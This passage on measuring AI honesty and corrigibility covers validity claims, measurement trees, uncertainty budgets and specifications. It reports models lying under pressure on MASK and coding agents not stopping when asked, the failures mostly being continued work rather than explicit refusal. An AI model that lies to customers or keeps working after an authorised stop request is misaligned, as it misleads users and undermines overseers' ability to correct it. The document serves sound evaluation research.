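A test that doesn't measure honesty in general may still support a narrower claim. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) assess validity claim by claim. They ask whether a claim concerns a criterion, which testers can observe directly, or a construct, which they have to infer. They also ask whether the testers measured what the claim is about or something else. Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. High accuracy on GPQA is much better evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry than that it can reason in general.

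Suppose that a model lies in 20% of its answers on a test like MASK. Someone could use that result to support any of these claims:

| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model lies in about 20% of answers to prompts of this kind | The prompts cover the kind fairly, and the grading is accurate |
| The model will seldom lie in our company's press statements | Test scores predict the lies that people find when they check real press statements |
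| The model is fairly honest | Scores agree with other tests of honesty, differ from tests of other traits and fit a theory of how honesty relates to them |

The claim about press statements doesn't require a theory of honesty. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a maths olympiad test that reliably predicts how well a system answers linear algebra questions. People can use the test for that purpose even if they disagree about what mathematical reasoning is. A company could choose a model by its MASK score in the same way, once it had checked the prediction. The claim that the model is fairly honest needs far more evidence, but it is the one readers are most likely to take from a score labelled "honesty".

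### A tree instead of a single number

In *Branching Out*, NIST researchers Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) propose measurement trees, which keep the parts of a score visible. The leaves are individual observations, each node above them summarises the nodes below it, and the root gives the overall result. The designer chooses the summary method for each node, such as the average or the maximum.

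In a pilot, the researchers scored three AI applications from 0 to 10 for the risk of invalid or unreliable output. One, a meal planner, scored 6.30 in scripted tests, 3.39 when people tried to make it fail and 2.80 in ordinary use. The tree's root uses the highest score, so the overall risk was 6.30, whereas an average would have been about 4.2. Anyone reading the tree can see this choice and trace the 6.30 back to a small number of scripted tests.

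Greenberg and colleagues prove that trees with the same structure and summary rules can be partially ordered if the values at each node can be ordered. One tree ranks above another only if it is at least as high at every node. In an earlier example, one model scored 90, 90 and 30 on three parts of an honesty test, and another scored 70 on each. Their averages are equal, and the second model ranks higher if models are compared by their lowest score. In the partial ordering, neither ranks above the other.

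The trees don't yet include measurement uncertainty, so Greenberg and colleagues advise using them to describe models rather than rank them. Showing a designer's choices in a tree also doesn't justify them. A node labelled "honesty" without a defined measurand is as vague as a single score would be.

### A specification for honesty

One such node could cover the shop assistant that a customer asks about a heater. The measurand would be the share of safety questions to which the assistant, given a sales target, gives the answer it believes to be true.

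| Part | What the specification says | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer | The assistant that customers use: one version of the weights, with the shop's system prompt, product database, filters and temperature | None, once the purpose is to assess this product |
| Population of situations | Questions about product safety, drawn at random from a year of the shop's chats | Whether a question about a toy counts as much as one about a kettle |
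| Pressure | The system prompt sets a sales target and mentions that talk of faults loses sales, but doesn't tell the assistant to lie | How much temptation the assistant ought to withstand |
| Belief criterion | In separate chats with no sales target, the assistant answers each question ten times, in two wordings; nine matching answers count as a belief | Very little, since nine out of ten is a convention |
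| Evasion | A reply that doesn't give the believed answer fails, whether it changes the subject, misleads with true statements or refuses | Whether refusing is as bad as concealing |
| Scoring | Each question on which the assistant has a belief counts once, and testers also publish the shares of lies, evasions and questions without a belief | Whether a lie about a scratch counts as much as one about a fire risk |

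In symbols, the score is

$$H = \frac{\text{questions on which the assistant states its belief}}{\text{questions on which it has a belief}}$$

Suppose the assistant has a belief on 900 of 1,000 questions. Under pressure, it states that belief 630 times, contradicts it 90 times and evades 180 times. Its score is 630/900, or 70%. Under MASK's official rule, which counts only lies against a model and includes the questions without a belief in the total, its score would be 910/1,000, or 91%.

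The specification also settles how to score the three assistants described earlier. The mistaken one passes and the misleading one fails. The guessing one has no belief, so its answer counts as neither a pass nor a failure. The shop would need a separate measure for unfounded claims.

Several of these details can change the result considerably. Ren and colleagues found that adding an instruction to be honest raised Llama 2 7B's MASK score by 12.2%, so the system prompt has to be part of the bearer. The number of runs matters too, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of MASK's examples in a single run but on 42.1% at least once in ten runs. If every example had the same 26.6% chance of producing a lie, ten runs would have produced at least one lie on about 95% of them. The lies are therefore concentrated on particular prompts, and a tester limited to 10,000 answers will learn more about the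 overall rate from new questions than from repeating old ones. Someone who worries about rare lies might still prefer the ten-run rule, which measures how many prompts produce at least one lie in ten runs.

The judge needs to read the whole reply. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports low agreement between MASK's labels and the verdicts of a model that read the full transcript. The model often found lies in answers that MASK's procedure labeled honest. This may be because MASK compares only one proposition in each example, while an answer can contain a lie about something else. A shop assistant that admits to the recall but invents a free repair service would pass the specification above, so testers would have to add a list of the other claims that matter.

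Developers also decide for themselves how to score evasion. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* counts evasions as honest, as well as all answers where the model's belief is unknown. It also gives a normalised score that leaves out the unknown cases, and bases its discussion on that score. Both are usable measurands, but readers need to know which one a percentage refers to.

The specification doesn't solve evaluation awareness. Questions from real chats may look less like a test than invented ones, but testers still can't confirm that the assistant treats them as real.

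### Who could settle the value judgements?

Medicine has long used definitions that depend partly on judgement. Bradburn and colleagues note that consensus conferences routinely decide the criteria for clinical categories. These decisions affect the statistics. For example, the American Heart Association had long treated blood pressure below about 140/90 as normal. In 2003 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute lowered the limit to 120/80, and many people no longer counted as normal even though their blood pressure hadn't changed. Each limit gives a definite count, as long as whoever publishes the count says which limit they used.

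For the shop assistant, a product-safety regulator could plausibly decide whether a refusal is as bad as concealment, and a panel of customers could help weigh scratches against fire risks. The shop knows best which questions its customers ask, but it shouldn't set the level of pressure alone, because it benefits from an easy test.

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* recommends writing the definition before building the test, partly so that users, policymakers and members of affected groups can argue about it. If the definition exists only in the test's code and grading prompts, few people outside machine learning can object to it. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) applies a similar idea by involving community members in defining what a good image of their culture is. *AI-Assisted Systematization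 for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) finds that AI assistance makes it more feasible to turn a broad concept into a precise one, though with limitations. AI can set out the possible rules on evasion, but a person still has to choose one.

No obvious body could set a definition of honesty for a general chatbot, which has no single role and serves people who disagree. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities drawn up with comments from more than 100 conference participants, calls such disagreement about AI behaviour "a fundamentally unsolvable problem". It adds that institutions manage disagreement in accepted ways, such as voting. A vote could make the definition legitimate and precise, but the minority would still mean something else by "honest".

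### A specification for stopping on request

Corrigibility is easiest to define tightly when the definition covers only one part of it. Suppose a company wants to know whether its coding agent will stop when asked. The measurand is the share of authorised stop requests after which the agent issues a stop command and does no further work on its task. The bearer is the agent with its tools and instructions. The situations are routine sessions drawn at random from the company's records, and the request arrives at a random point, with a signature that the agent can check. Testers also report how often the agent stops when the request comes from an unauthorised source, such as a file it is reading.

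This follows the design of Biyani and colleagues, who define each test by its task, the record of work so far, the agent, the request and the point at which the request arrives. In their two benchmarks, only 17% and 29% of non-compliant responses formally postponed or refused the shutdown, and most of the others issued the next command, so a tester who counted only refusals would miss most non-compliance. A test must also keep the mix of requests fixed, because compliance varies with the type of request. In the recorded developer sessions, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, three times its rate for all requests in those sessions.

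Three choices are value judgements: who counts as authorised, whether the agent may delay stopping for a minute to avoid corrupting a file, and how many false stops are acceptable to prevent one missed stop. The company can settle them if the agent affects only the company's own code. If the agent controls something that could hurt other people, a regulator has a better claim to decide.

Stopping is only one kind of correction. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a governance framework for military AI agents, proposes a Correction Impact Ratio for others:

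$$\text{CIR} = \frac{\text{actual change in behaviour}}{\text{intended change in behaviour}}$$

If an operator tells a drone to slow down by 20 km/h and it slows by 12, the ratio of actual to requested change is 0.6. The framework requires a ratio of at least 0.6 for moderate corrections and 0.9 for large ones. However, the definition measures only the size of the change, so a drone that sped up by 20 km/h would score 1.0 unless the testers also recorded direction.

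Neither measure covers manipulating the operator or building helpers that can't be stopped, so "stop compliance" is a more accurate name than "corrigibility". Nayebi's design has separate aims for deference, access to the off switch and truthfulness, which suggest some of the other branches a corrigibility tree would need. A specification should also state its circumstances, as Thorstad does. The circumstances here are routine coding sessions, which provide little evidence about an agent that is close to causing a catastrophe.

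### An uncertainty budget

Metrologists list every source of uncertainty in a result, with its size, in an uncertainty budget. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that evaluators have to do the same once they have defined what they are measuring. It adds that for generative models, the sources include context and small prompt changes as well as sampling.

Suppose that a model scores 80% for honesty on 1,000 items. The sampling standard error is about 1.3 points. Suppose also that nobody has said how to count evasions, and that defensible rules would give scores from 50% to 80%. If every value in that range is equally acceptable, the standard uncertainty from the definition is

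$$\frac{80 - 50}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 8.7 \text{ points}$$

To complete the budget, assume that errors by the LLM judge contribute 1.5 points and the choice of wordings 2 points. The last column of the table shows what happens if the testers decide that evasions count against the model:

| Source of uncertainty | Rule undecided, 1,000 items | Rule undecided, 100,000 items | Rule decided, 1,000 items |
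|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| LLM judge | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wording | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Counting rule | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Combined | 9.1 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

Using 100 times as many items reduces the combined uncertainty by only 0.1 points, because the definition sets what JCGM calls the practical minimum uncertainty. Adding one sentence about evasions to the definition reduces it by about 6 points. (The sampling error rises slightly in the last column because the score is now 50%.) Wording is then the largest source of uncertainty, so the testers would gain more from trying extra wordings than from adding items.

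The figure of 8.7 points assumes the uniform distribution. It rises to about 12.6 if the only candidates are the three rules that gave 80%, 71% and 50% earlier, weighted equally. A choice between rules also may not belong in a budget at all. Bradburn and colleagues point out that a table of results can mean either that researchers believe there is one correct value but are unsure what it is, or that they think the concept is too loose to have one. Counting rules are an example of the second case, so publishing the score under each rule is more informative than publishing "65%, give or take 9".

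Comparing two models doesn't remove the problem, because changing the rule affects some models more than others, as it did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B on MASK.

### What remains unsettled

Even a complete specification would leave practical questions open. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists several unsolved problems that affect the shop's test. These include how to validate LLM judges, how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards, how to compare or combine conflicting results, and how to involve users and the public. The shop could find out how well its own test predicts what happens after release by checking a sample of real chats each month. There is little standard practice to follow; NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*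 describes consistent methods as "only beginning to emerge".

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* argues that the field needs a general theory of measurement as well as better tests. Without one, it says, different groups will keep producing results that nobody can compare. The proposed theory would include a check on whether numbers are appropriate at all. Before assigning honesty scores, researchers would have to show that "at least as honest as" orders models the way "greater than or equal to" orders numbers. For example, if A is at least as honest as B, and B is at least as honest as C, then A must be at least as honest as C.

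This can fail. Suppose that three models have these rates of honest answers in three roles:

| Model | Shop assistant | Pharmacy assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| C | 50% | 90% | 70% |

If "more honest" means "honest more often in most roles", A is more honest than B, B than C, and C than A. No set of overall scores can represent that order. An average would give all three models 70%, but it assumes that the roles matter equally. The rates within each role are still valid quantities. According to *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, it would be useful to prove that some properties can't be measured, because such properties may also be harder to control.

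### Is a tight definition too narrow?

People who ask whether a model is honest want to know whether they can trust it, and a score for product-safety questions in one shop seems a poor answer. Bradburn and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. A concept built for one purpose serves that purpose better, but definitions multiply and findings about one don't transfer to the others. They give the example of race, which epidemiologists define by regional heritage and geneticists define by patterns in the genome.

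The best reply is that decisions about trust are often narrow too. The shop has to decide whether to use this assistant for these customers, so a rate measured on their questions is more useful than a general honesty score of uncertain meaning. Medical researchers treat quality of life similarly. They can measure pain, mobility and anxiety well separately, and a painkiller trial mainly needs the pain score. Several narrow scores would also show the shop whether its assistant's weakness is lying, leaving things out or guessing, each of which may need a different remedy.

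That reply works less well for the developer of a general model, who can't list every situation in advance. Narrow scores help that developer only if the rates in some roles predict the rates in others. If such predictions kept succeeding, there would be good reason to speak of a model's honesty in general, and if they failed, the developer would know not to rely on that general term.

A developer with ten narrow scores may also be tempted to advertise the best and leave out the rest. Publishing the list of measurands before running the tests would prevent this selective reporting.
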